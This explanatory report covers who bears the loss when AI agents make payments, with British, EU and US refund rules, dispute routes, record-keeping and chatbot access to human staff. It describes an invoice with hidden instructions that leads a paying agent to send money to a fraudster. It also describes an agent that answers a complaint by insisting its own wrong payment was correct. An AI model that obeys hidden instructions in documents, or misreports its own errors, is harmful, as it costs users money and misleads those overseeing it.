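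If a credential is stolen, the customer bears at most £35 of the loss in Britain and €50 in the EU. Customers lose this protection if they acted fraudulently, or if they failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep the credential safe. The FCA interprets gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness. Connecting an agent through a regulated provider, using the bank's own procedure, should fall well short of that, but typing a banking password into an unregulated agent is riskier.

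A bank that should have required strong customer authentication but didn't must bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently. Solicitors Journal explains that this authentication uses two independent factors and makes the payer aware of the amount and payee. An agent may choose the amount and payee long after the customer's fingerprint check, so banks have a financial reason to establish whether that check is enough.

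### When a fraudster deceives the agent

On 2 December 2026, the British security think tank Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, which shows how a deceived agent could leave its user without a refund. In its hypothetical example, a very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

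The business could first claim that the payment was unauthorised. The bank would reply that the owner knowingly let the agent settle invoices. RUSI argues that the outcome should depend on what the owner allowed, because permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose recipients. If the owner gave only the narrower permission, the business has a good case that it never consented to pay the new account.

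The other route is Britain's reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. A claim can fail if the customer was grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. But under the scheme's definition, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI worries that such payments could fall outside both routes because they may be treated as authorised and no human was deceived.

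A bank would find it hard to claim both that the customer consented to the payment and that the customer was not deceived. If the agent's decision to pay counts as the customer's, deceiving the agent should arguably count as deceiving the customer. If it doesn't, the bank has to explain how the customer consented. This argument could close the gap that RUSI describes, but until a court or regulator accepts it, each customer may have to fight for a refund.

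The gap could also lead to different outcomes for victims of similar frauds. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its standalone website, fraudsters set up copies, and RUSI cites a report that ChatGPT included some of them in its shopping answers. A customer who follows such an answer and pays by bank transfer has personally been deceived, which is the situation the scheme is meant to cover. If an agent finds the same site and pays, the customer may have no claim under the scheme, despite having had less chance to notice the fraud.

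Under Regulation E in the United States, a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster makes it using account details that the consumer was tricked into revealing. A fraudster who tricks the agent into paying doesn't need those details, so this rule probably doesn't apply there. The comment on credit cards also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A cardholder could argue that a person who hid instructions for the agent in an invoice did this.

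The EU has no general refund right for people deceived into making a payment. According to the European Parliament's summary of negotiators' November 2025 deal on the new Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer deceived by someone impersonating the bank, provided the customer reported the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks would also be liable if they failed to implement required fraud prevention measures. A payment that a fraudster starts or changes would count as unauthorised.

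That last rule might help a customer whose agent was deceived, but a court would have to decide whether hidden text in an invoice "changes" a payment the agent has not yet ordered. The full Parliament has not yet voted on the regulation, and the regulation's fraud rules would apply only from late 2028.

### Why the stop must also reach the bank

In most of these systems, the customer's position improves greatly once the bank knows the agent's authority has ended, but pressing stop in the agent provider's app may not notify the bank.

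Suppose an American customer's agent sends $180 to the wrong payee every ten minutes from 22:00. The customer presses stop in the provider's app at 22:17, but a fault keeps the agent running and the provider doesn't tell the bank. By the time the customer phones the bank at 22:45, five payments have gone out, and the customer is liable to the bank for all $900. If the app had notified the bank at 22:17, the customer would have been liable for only the first two payments, or $360. The customer can try to recover the other $540 from the provider.

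CFPB comments on liability under Regulation E allow a consumer to give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and the notice can count even if no particular employee receives it. Someone acting for the consumer can also give notice, although the bank may ask for proof of their authority. These rules appear to let an agent provider notify the bank for the customer. The comments on credit cards likewise allow someone other than the cardholder to give notice of possible unauthorised use.

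Some providers have their own duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB FAQs, a company that doesn't hold the customer's account can still be a "financial institution" under the regulation if it issues the means of access and agrees to provide transfers. Pressing the stop button in that company's app might therefore count as notice to a financial institution, but a customer can't tell from the button whether it does.

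British law is less clear about whom the customer must tell to stop the payments. A customer can withdraw consent to a series of payments and might argue that pressing stop in the provider's app is enough, but notifying the bank is safer. Customers are not liable for unauthorised payments made after they report misuse to the bank, unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must let customers report misuse at any time and, if asked, give them a way to prove they reported it for 18 months afterwards.

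The stop button should therefore send a notice to every bank and card issuer whose credential the agent holds. The notice should identify the customer and the credential, state that all the agent's authority has ended, and give the time the customer pressed the button. Each bank should reply with the time it received the notice, and the app should show the customer both timestamps. If a bank doesn't reply within a minute, the app should show that bank's emergency phone number. During setup, the provider can get the customer's permission to send these notices, so that the bank has no reason to question them later.

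Notice also puts the duty to act on the company best able to prevent further loss. A judge made this argument in a separate opinion in *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones*, a 1983 Utah case about a spouse's use of a credit card. The judge accepted that the cardholder should bear the risk at first but thought the issuer could best protect everyone involved after notice.

### Who should pay?

One proposal would make customers bear the cost of whatever they delegated. This gives them a reason to choose an agent carefully, keep its mandate narrow and stop it promptly. If someone else always paid, a customer could let an agent buy anything and claim a refund for whatever disappointed them. The best objection is that customers can't inspect the software or prevent its mistakes. In Yan's experiment, people often approved actions that went beyond the task, even when asked about every action. Making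 them pay for such errors would punish them without making the agent more accurate.

Another proposal would make the agent provider pay when the agent exceeds its mandate. A New York enforcement attorney supported this at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Liability would give the provider a financial reason to reduce errors, which it can do because it selects the model, tests it and decides which checks to run before each payment. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that the attorney also thought an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its maker, and suggested that consumers could sue under product liability law.

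Some companies are instead shifting responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The strongest objection to provider liability is that a provider could avoid it by writing broader mandates. An agent authorised to "manage household finances" can hardly exceed its authority by paying a stranger. UK consumer law partly addresses this by giving an ambiguous term in a consumer contract the meaning most favourable to the consumer. That doesn't help when the term is clear but far too broad. Provider liability also does little to protect customers if the provider is insolvent or if they built the agent themselves.

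Under a third approach, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The customer doesn't have to work out which company caused the error, and the bank has the payment records and a reason to block suspicious payments. Britain and the EU already use this approach for unauthorised payments through payment initiation providers, which must compensate the bank if they were responsible. These providers must also hold insurance or a similar guarantee, so the bank has a better chance of getting the money back.

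The main objection is that easy refunds attract false claims. *emerchantpay* (The Paypers, 2026) reports the payment company's estimate that UK consumers obtained £3.5 billion in a year by disputing legitimate payments. The company sells payment services to merchants, and its estimate appears to apply an average refund of £441 to all 7.9 million people who made such a dispute. If the average covers only the 6.5 million who were compensated, the total falls to about £2.9 billion. Even the lower figure is large, and an agent gives dishonest customers a new excuse, because the bank can often see what the agent spent but not what the customer asked for. Banks might respond by refusing all outside agents. RUSI notes that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned customers in October about a "liability transfer".

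When a payment falls outside a recorded mandate, the bank should probably refund the customer first and the provider should bear the final cost. The bank could check the payment against the mandate before refunding, which would defeat many false claims. A customer whose mandate listed payees would quickly get back the £720 lost on the misread bill. If the mandate only mentioned household bills, the provider could argue that the payments were a bad choice within the mandate, and the customer might not get the money back.

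### American Express's promise

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect customers from charges caused by registered AI agents' errors. The card issuer would then pay for some mistakes that Regulation Z would probably leave the cardholder to pay for. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions.

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
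- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the customer's authenticated "purchase intent", meaning a record of what the customer approved.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where possible.

An eligible customer would recover the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. American Express may reject a claim if it can't verify what the customer wanted, for example, if the customer asked for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one. It can also change the terms at any time.

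The promise therefore covers agents that exceed the mandate, but not those that follow it and choose badly. It might cover a deceived agent if the fraud led to a purchase that differed from the approved record. It would not help if the customer approved a record that the agent had got wrong, as can happen with an AP2 mandate, because the purchase would match that record.

In October, American Express published a framework for producing these records. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the agent submits the customer's instructions and limits, such as the merchant and maximum budget, and the customer authenticates and approves them. American Express then creates an identifier and a proof token, which the agent uses to obtain a payment credential. The issuer can check the purchase against the approved instructions before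 it goes through. At that point the framework had no live integrations, and American Express had not yet published the full terms of the protection. The protection would not cover the misread bill in any case, because the agent paid it by bank transfer.

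## How can a customer contest what an agent did?

Mills sets four conditions for contesting an agent's action. The customer has to recognise that something went wrong, the firm needs records of what happened, someone has to understand the decision well enough to explain it, and the customer needs a clear place to complain, even if some of the companies involved aren't financial firms. In the misread bill example, an alert about an unfamiliar payee meets the first condition. A copy of the bill, kept with the payment order, would provide both the record and the explanation, because it would show that the agent took the account number from the wrong place. Where to complain depends on how the agent paid and who supplied it.

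### Where to take a £180 dispute

| Route | Customer's deadline | Company's deadline | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a UK bank as unauthorised | Promptly, and within 13 months of the debit | Refund by the end of the next business day | The bank says the customer consented |
| Card chargeback | Usually 120 days | Varies by network and stage | Bank transfers and stablecoins have no chargeback |
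| Regulation E error claim at a US bank | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 10 business days, or 45 days with provisional credit | The agent's access usually makes the payment authorised |
| Formal complaint to a UK financial firm | Best made at once | 15 business days for most payment complaints, eight weeks for most others | An unregulated provider may have no complaints procedure |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Six months from the firm's final response | None fixed | It can't normally hear a complaint about an unregulated provider |
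| Court claim against the agent provider | Generally six years in England and Wales | Set by the court | The customer has to prove the case, perhaps against a company abroad |

Suppose the agent sent a single £180 payment to the wrong company on 1 March. A British customer should first report it to the bank. The regulations require a report "without undue delay" as well as within the 13-month limit, so someone who spots the payment on 2 March and waits until January to report it may lose the right to a refund.

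If the bank decides that the customer consented, it must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money when the payment order contained the wrong account details. If it fails, the customer can demand in writing the information they need to pursue the recipient. A company that never billed this customer has no obvious right to keep the £180, but if it refuses to return the money, the customer has to sue.

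A customer who disagrees with the bank can make a formal complaint and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free, independent service set up by Parliament to settle disputes between consumers and financial firms. The Ombudsman takes the law into account but bases its decisions on what is fair and reasonable, so it can uphold a complaint even while the law on agents' consent is unsettled. Its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

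If the agent paid by card, the customer can normally ask for a chargeback until 29 June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that issuers generally reimburse cardholders for unauthorised payments first and may then pass the loss to the merchant's bank. The merchant can respond with evidence of a valid sale, so it matters which category of claim the customer chooses. If the customer claims fraud, the merchant can reply that the customer's own agent used a genuine credential. But a company that has supplied nothing to this customer will struggle to answer a claim that it provided no service. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that these categories will shape many early disputes, because payment systems have to fit each case into an existing one.

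An American customer whose agent paid from a bank account can dispute the payment through the error procedure in Regulation E. The customer has 60 days from when the bank sends the statement to report the error. The bank must finish investigating within 10 business days, or provisionally credit the disputed money and take up to 45 days, or up to 90 for some transfers, including debit card purchases. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, and it often will when an agent made the payment. But it must explain its findings in writing and, on request, provide copies of the documents it relied on, which the customer can use in a dispute with the agent provider.

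A claim against the provider goes to the company that probably made the mistake. In Britain, a regulated payment initiation provider must handle complaints and is subject to the Ombudsman. Neither may apply to a technology company whose agent types a card number into a website. The customer can still sue, since UK consumer law requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. Small claims courts in England and Wales hear most claims up to £10,000, but few people will sue an overseas company over £180. In the United States, the provider's terms may require customers to use private arbitration instead.

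Customers keep their legal rights against the bank when a payment is made by instant transfer, but getting the money back depends on whether it is still in the recipient's account. Most dispute routes are unavailable for stablecoin payments. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement. The protocol includes no right to a reversal or chargeback. Issuers that can freeze tokens usually do so only when a court or the police request it. A customer whose unregulated agent paid this way may only be able to sue the agent's provider, because the recipient could be an anonymous wallet.

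### The record a fair dispute needs

Accurate records don't always settle a dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a permission to shop that the customer granted weeks earlier, and the retailer could not see the newer restriction.

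A fair dispute about the misread bill would need seven records, which several companies hold between them.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in force at 22:00 | Agent provider, and the bank if it enforces limits | Whether the agent could pay this company |
| Changes to the mandate | Whoever runs the settings screen | Whether an update or another person widened it |
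| Customer's instruction | Agent provider | What the customer asked for |
| What the agent saw | Agent provider | Whether the bill was forged, unclear or misread |
| Payment order and result | Bank | The amount, payee and time |
| Alerts and replies | Bank or agent provider | When the customer knew, and whether they approved |
| Time of any stop | The app and each bank it notified | Which payments came too late |

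What the agent saw is the easiest of these to lose. A web page can change within an hour, so the provider has to save a copy when the agent reads it. FBT Gibbons makes the same point about merchants' terms, which may change between the customer's instruction and the purchase.

FBT Gibbons also wants a record of why the agent chose one option over another. An AI model's own explanation is weak evidence, because it can sound plausible without matching how the model reached its answer. A record of the options the agent had is more useful. In the earlier example of the flight with a one-hour connection, saved search results would show whether a sensible connection was available for $20 more.

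Luitel proposes a task reference to join the companies' records. The provider creates a random number for each job, links it to the limits the customer approved and signs the result. Every request carries the number, and the retailer and payment service store it with their own records. The number contains no name or account details, but it could still let companies track someone's activity, so Luitel would make it short-lived and show it only to those taking part. The companies' clocks also need to agree, because a two-minute difference could make a payment that came after the customer's stop appear to have come before it.

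US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users in a "custodial" role to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel notes that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop the technical standards, but it has started with agents inside organisations and left consumers' agents for later.

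### What a signed mandate proves

AP2 produces signed mandates and receipts that the parties can use as evidence. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, developed with Google, is similarly meant to provide a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. A valid signature shows that the text was signed with a particular key and has not been altered since. If the signed mandate lists five payees and the agent paid a sixth, a computer can confirm in seconds that the payment was outside the mandate.

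The signature doesn't show that the customer read the text, that the agent turned their request into the right conditions, or what a vague phrase covers. *ADRP*, a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, therefore distinguishes disputes that code can resolve using the signed records from disputes that depend on interpretation. For disputes over interpretation, it relies on criteria the parties wrote down beforehand and sends the case to arbitration if those criteria are missing or unclear.

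The proposal's September version, IETF's *ADRP* (2026), reports that about 40% of cases in decentralised arbitration were about ambiguous terms, based on data from the service Kleros. It also reports that Upwork, Stripe Connect and eBay resolve between 60% and 95% of disputes automatically. Those services deal mostly with online work and sales, so the figures are weak evidence about household bills. They do suggest that many arguments about meaning will remain even with a better log.

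A one-line definition in the mandate can prevent some of these arguments. If the mandate defined a household bill as one in the customer's name and for the customer's address, the misread payment would clearly fall outside it. The arbitration part is less attractive for consumers. UK law treats a term that forces a consumer into arbitration over a claim of £5,000 or less as unfair, so a British customer with a £180 dispute could ignore such a term.

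### What Visa and Mastercard require

Visa's rules have explicitly covered agents since April 2026, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention them when FBT Gibbons compared the two. Visa requires a company offering agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match the user's limits and keep transaction records, according to the article on Mondaq.

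According to *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, the provider must keep its agreement with the cardholder for as long as their relationship lasts and order confirmations for at least 120 days. The confirmations must include the goods, total price, currency and merchant's contact details.

These periods are too short for many disputes. Under Visa's minimum, a provider could delete the confirmation of a 1 March purchase on 29 June, nine months before the last date for reporting an unauthorised payment in Britain. If a customer closes their account with the provider after a bad payment, Visa's rules may no longer require the provider to keep the agreement that would settle the dispute.

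The networks' dispute rules don't yet account for purchases by agents either. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from independent merchants in Europe. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that neither network's public guide has a dispute code for agents, a field for the mandate, or a question about how the agent interpreted its limits. Visa accepts that payments made without a person present need new models for signed intent, basket data and liability.

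Some established kinds of evidence also prove less when an agent pays. Visa lets a merchant defend an online sale by showing that the device and card match an earlier purchase the customer didn't dispute. An agent that always runs on the same servers could produce that match every time, even when it buys something the customer forbade.

According to TinyFish, Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Such a rule could defeat a chargeback, but it can't override a cardholder's statutory rights, so a customer who loses a chargeback may still have a legal claim. In Britain, for example, a credit card issuer shares the merchant's liability for a breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

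### Who should have to prove what happened

In Britain, the bank has to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical breakdown. It must also support any allegation of fraud or gross negligence with evidence (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Under American law, the bank must also show that a disputed electronic transfer was authorised, but it can often do so by showing that the customer gave the agent access.

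No such rule helps a customer who sues an unregulated agent provider. The customer has to prove the claim, largely from logs that the provider wrote and stores, and may have only a memory of what the mandate allowed. FBT Gibbons predicts that the party with the better record will often control how the dispute is framed.

In Britain, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were wrongly convicted after the Post Office relied on figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting software. They couldn't examine the software, and courts presumed that it worked properly.

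A fairer rule would count a missing record against the company that should have kept it. If a customer plausibly says that the mandate named five payees, and the provider can't produce the mandate, the adjudicator should accept the customer's version. Dishonest customers might exploit missing records, but providers can prevent this by keeping proper records. The customer would still have to show the loss, and a complete record could defeat the claim.

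Keeping every record for years would put customers' privacy at risk, because copies of bills reveal where people live, what they owe and sometimes their health. In Britain, a reasonable minimum would be 13 months, to match the reporting deadline, with a duty to preserve the relevant records once a dispute starts. Customers can already use data protection law to request their personal data from the bank and the provider. This is normally free and takes about a month, so they should ask on the day they complain.

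### When the agent did something other than pay

A wrong payment has a known amount, but the loss from other actions may have to be calculated. If an agent switches an insurance policy, applies for a loan or sells an investment, undoing the action may still leave the customer worse off than before.

An agent might replace a customer's home insurance policy with one that costs £60 less a year but excludes floods. British customers can usually cancel a new home policy within 14 days, but cancelling doesn't reinstate the old one, and the former insurer may refuse to restore it or charge more. If a flood causes £8,000 of damage on the tenth day, only compensation can make up the loss. The old policy would have paid £7,750 after a £250 excess, and the customer saved £60 by switching, so the fair sum is £7,690.

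The agent may also have answered the new insurer's questions wrongly. If it carelessly left out an earlier claim and the insurer would have charged £250 instead of £200, the insurer can pay only 80% of a new claim. A customer who contests the reduction has to argue about a statement the agent made in their name, possibly on a form they never saw.

Customers can also withdraw from most British consumer loans within 14 days. They repay the money with interest for the days they had it. On £5,000 at 15% a year, ten days' interest is about £21. If the agent has already spent the £5,000, the customer still has to repay it from other funds. Withdrawing doesn't erase the lender's search from the customer's credit file, where other lenders can usually see it for a year. A full remedy would include getting the lender to correct the file.

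Investments are harder because the price keeps moving. Suppose an agent wrongly sells 100 shares at £50 each, leaving the customer with £5,000 in cash. Before dealing costs and tax, the customer's loss depends on the share price when they find out.

| Price on discovery | Cost of buying back 100 shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| £45 | £4,500 | None, and the customer has £500 left over |
| £50 | £5,000 | None |
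| £55 | £5,500 | £500 |

A customer who discovers the sale at £55 could wait to see how the price moves. If it rises to £65, they might claim £1,500, and if it falls to £45, they could buy the shares back and keep the difference. To prevent this, the calculation should normally use the price when the customer could first have bought the shares back.

But the customer may not have the extra £500. At £55, the £5,000 buys only 90 shares and leaves £50. If the provider takes months to pay and the price reaches £65, the last ten shares cost £650, so the customer needs an extra £600. The provider should bear that increase because its delay caused it. The simplest remedy is for the provider to buy back the missing shares at once and argue about liability afterwards.

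The loss from a wrong purchase depends on where the money would otherwise have been. If the agent put £5,000 into a fund that fell to £4,000, a customer who would have kept cash has lost £1,000. If the mandate required a different fund that fell to £4,500 over the same period, the loss is £500. The Ombudsman tries to put customers back in the position they would have been in, and it can use a market index or savings rate when nobody can tell what they would have done. A recorded mandate reduces the need for these benchmarks.

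### Cancellation windows at machine speed

A cancellation window lets the customer undo a contract within a set period without proving that anyone made a mistake. British shoppers can return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery, and similar periods cover many insurance policies and loans. These rights don't cover hotel bookings for specific dates. They also exclude financial products whose price moves with the market, because a buyer could otherwise wait two weeks and cancel only if the price fell.

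These periods are useful only if the customer knows about the contract. An agent can agree to one at 03:00 and receive the documents in a mailbox the customer never opens. If the customer checks the agent's activity every 30 days and the agent is equally likely to act on any of those days, a 14-day window will close before the next check in about 53% of cases.

An agent can also act faster than the customer can cancel. Within a minute, it might change energy supplier, cancel the old direct debit and spend the expected saving on something else. Cancelling the new energy contract wouldn't undo the other two steps. For actions that are hard to reverse, a delay beforehand works better than a right to cancel afterwards. An insurance agent could choose a new policy immediately but keep the old one running for 48 hours while the customer considers the change. The provider should also send the cancellation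 deadline directly to the customer, and the cancellation period should start only when that message arrives. Such delays wouldn't work for an investment agent meant to respond to prices within seconds, so it needs tight limits on what it can trade.

### Complaints written and settled by AI

Mills finds that AI already improves the structure and clarity of some complaints, and expects it to help people understand their rights and gather evidence. This could matter most to someone who would otherwise give up on recovering £180. But he finds that it makes other complaints worse by adding irrelevant legal arguments, which put strain on firms and the Ombudsman. As complaints become easier to produce, genuine cases could get lost among automated ones.

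Chargebacks were already increasing. The Green Sheet's *Chargebacks911 warns AI agents are creating new era of dispute risk* (2026) gives a forecast of 324 million a year by 2028, 24% more than in 2025. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it benefits from such warnings.

The volume of complaints alone can change outcomes because of the Ombudsman's fees. In 2025–26 it charged a firm £650 for most cases beyond a small free allowance, whoever won. A bank facing a £180 complaint would save money by paying the customer even if the claim were false. Since April 2025, claims companies and law firms have had to pay up to £250 a case, which discourages them from submitting thousands of weak complaints. Customers pay nothing, so they have no such reason to hold back complaints written by their own AI. Charging them would be a poor solution because it would deter people with small but genuine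 losses. It would be better for the Ombudsman to ask for details of the payment, the mandate and the firm's reply in a fixed form, and to ignore the pages of legal argument.

Firms are also automating their side of disputes. Visa is piloting a tool that uses generative AI to draft merchants' responses to disputes and predicts each merchant's chance of winning. Mills expects that some complaints will eventually pass between a customer's agent and a firm's agent, which might fix a problem before it becomes a formal complaint. IETF's *ADP* (2025), a draft that has since expired, proposed a common format for such exchanges, with a linked record of every step.

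If the wrong payee is clearly not on a signed list, two agents could agree a full refund within minutes. But the agent that misread the bill shouldn't handle the complaint, because it may repeat the mistake and its provider may be the company at fault. An agent also needs separate authority to settle. Otherwise, it might accept £50 for a £180 loss because its instructions favour a quick result. The firm should send its final response to the customer as well as the agent, because that response starts the six-month period for going to the Ombudsman.

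Mills says automated systems must be able to pass complex or sensitive cases to people. A person should decide the case if the parties disagree about what a mandate means, a record is missing or the firm accuses the customer of fraud. A person should also decide if the customer is vulnerable or the loss could leave them unable to pay for rent or food. An agent can prepare the file, but the file should include the original bill and the bank's own record, because a summary could repeat the disputed mistake.

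## Why does automation make a person harder to reach, and do rights to human help fix it?

When a record is missing or a mandate is vague, a person should decide the dispute, but many customers already struggle to reach one. Mills cites the FCA's 2024 Financial Lives survey, in which 45% of people with low financial capability agreed that they had suitable ways to contact a financial firm when they needed to, compared with 65% of all adults. This suggests that the people least able to sort out a wrong payment alone also find it hardest to get help, though the survey didn't measure how much of that difficulty was due to automation.

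An automated service can answer customers at midnight, when a call centre is closed, but it can also keep them from reaching the only employee able to correct a mistake.

### When a customer who gives up counts as a success

Many firms judge an automated service by its containment rate, the share of customer contacts it ends without passing them to a person. The rate is easy to calculate and closely tracks savings on staff, but customers who gave up count the same as those who got help.

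Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank's chatbot in a day. It solves the problem for 500, gives 100 a wrong answer that they believe, and passes 200 to staff. The other 200 give up. The containment rate, which is the share of customers who aren't passed to staff, is 80%, although the chatbot helped only half the customers. If the bank then hides the "speak to a person" option behind two more menus, another 50 people might give up before reaching staff. Containment would rise to 85%, and a manager with a containment target would look better, although the chatbot had helped no more customers.

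A bank could instead count problems that stay solved, for example by checking whether the customer contacts it again about the same payment within 30 days. This catches many wrong answers but misses people who have given up, so the bank would also need to phone a sample of customers whose chats ended without a person joining.

Containment also understates how many staff a bank needs, because chatbots mostly take the easy work. Suppose that of 1,000 contacts, 700 are simple questions that take an employee four minutes each and 300 are disputes that take 15. Handling them all takes 7,300 minutes of staff time. If the chatbot handles every simple question, it removes 70% of the contacts but only 38% of the work. A bank that cut its staff by 70% would have 2,190 minutes of staff time for 4,500 minutes of disputes, so customers would find it harder to reach a person even though the chatbot had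 worked perfectly.

### Other obstacles on the way to a person

Some chatbots transfer customers to a person only for categories of problem they recognise, so a customer with a new kind of fault can't get through. For example, a customer types "my agent paid the wrong company", and the chatbot treats this as a question about a recent payment and displays the payment. When the customer replies that this didn't help, the chatbot returns to the opening menu. A simple remedy is to offer a person after the second unsuccessful answer, whatever the subject.

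Even a customer who finds the phone number may fail the identity check. Banks often send a code to the customer's phone, which doesn't help if a thief has the phone. Some ask about recent payments, but a customer who uses an agent may not know what it paid last week. A customer who has just seen £360 disappear may also forget a password they use every day.

Banks make these checks because fraudsters phone them too. But stopping an agent by phone should take less proof than moving money, just as narrowing a mandate should be easier than widening it. The bank can freeze the agent after a basic check and require full proof of identity before restarting it or paying a refund to a new account.

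The employee who answers may have no power to help. They may see only what the customer sees, be unable to suspend the agent's credential, or have a refund limit of £50 when the customer has lost £180. The firm can truthfully report that the customer spoke to a person, even if that person could only open a ticket and apologise.

Agents add another obstacle because several companies may be involved in one payment. The bank sees a valid instruction and refers the customer to the agent provider. The provider sees that its software called the right service and refers the customer to the model developer or back to the bank. Mills gives the example of financial firms whose apps work inside ChatGPT, where a customer may not know whether the firm, the model provider or the platform is responsible. A customer who has to wait 40 minutes for each of three companies can spend two hours waiting without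 getting a decision.

Sometimes the agent that misread a bill also answers the customer's complaint, and replies that the payment was correct. If the provider's system marks the conversation as resolved, no employee sees it, and the provider misses a warning that other customers may have the same problem.

### What research on sludge adds

The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" in 2018 for friction that keeps people from doing what is good for them. Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018), a study of how Americans deal with public services, divides the burden into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of working out what to do, such as which company to call about an agent's payment. Compliance costs include waiting on hold and sending the same bill twice. Psychological costs are the stress and shame, which can be worst for someone who already feels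 foolish for trusting the agent.

Small losses are the most likely to go uncorrected. Suppose a fault makes an agent overpay a phone company by £15 a month for each of 5,000 customers, and each customer would need an hour to get it corrected. Many would reasonably decide that it wasn't worth the time. If none of the 5,000 pursued it, together they would lose £75,000 a month, even though no company had refused anyone a refund.

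Human help can increase enrolment in public benefits. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those given information about the programme and 18% of those also offered help with the application over the phone. However, the extra people who enrolled were on average less needy than those who enrolled unaided.

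Removing human help seems to have the opposite effect. Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas around US Social Security offices before and after the offices closed. The number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%, with larger effects among people with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices appears to explain part of the fall, so a bank that replaces one contact route and leaves the others as they were could overload them.

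Neither study involved a bank or a chatbot, and a benefits application is longer than most payment disputes. The comparison still seems useful because in both cases someone may be entitled to money but has to get through a process to receive it. Some friction protects the customer, such as a delay before an agent's spending limit rises, but a delay in reporting a wrong payment mostly protects the firm.

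### The American chatbot report and what became of it

In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (June 2023), the CFPB estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. It also cited an estimate that chatbots saved about $0.70 per interaction compared with human staff, or $8 billion a year. The CFPB described customers caught in "doom loops", unable to get a useful answer or reach a person.

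Much of the evidence came from complaints, which can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, because people who got a quick answer had no reason to write to a regulator. The chatbots of 2023 were also far less capable than those of late 2026, and many followed fixed scripts. A better model would understand more questions, but it would not let a customer reach a person if the bank had decided not to offer that option.

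The CFPB went further that October with an advisory opinion on a law that requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. In its view, a bank could break that law by making customers wait too long or deal with a chatbot that didn't understand them. In August 2024, it announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing one button.

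The rule never arrived, and the CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists it among 13 advisory opinions withdrawn at the same time. According to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the CFPB said in its notice that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would keep reviewing whether to retain the documents. In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) still described the withdrawal as a final rule that withdrew many of the documents the CFPB had issued since 2011. The CFPB's acting director wrote in the *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers the period to December 2025, that the agency was working to reverse his predecessors' "abuses and overreach".

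The law still requires large American banks to answer customers' information requests in a timely way, but the regulator has withdrawn its published view that a useless chatbot can breach that duty. The 2023 report was research and gave customers no rights.

### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

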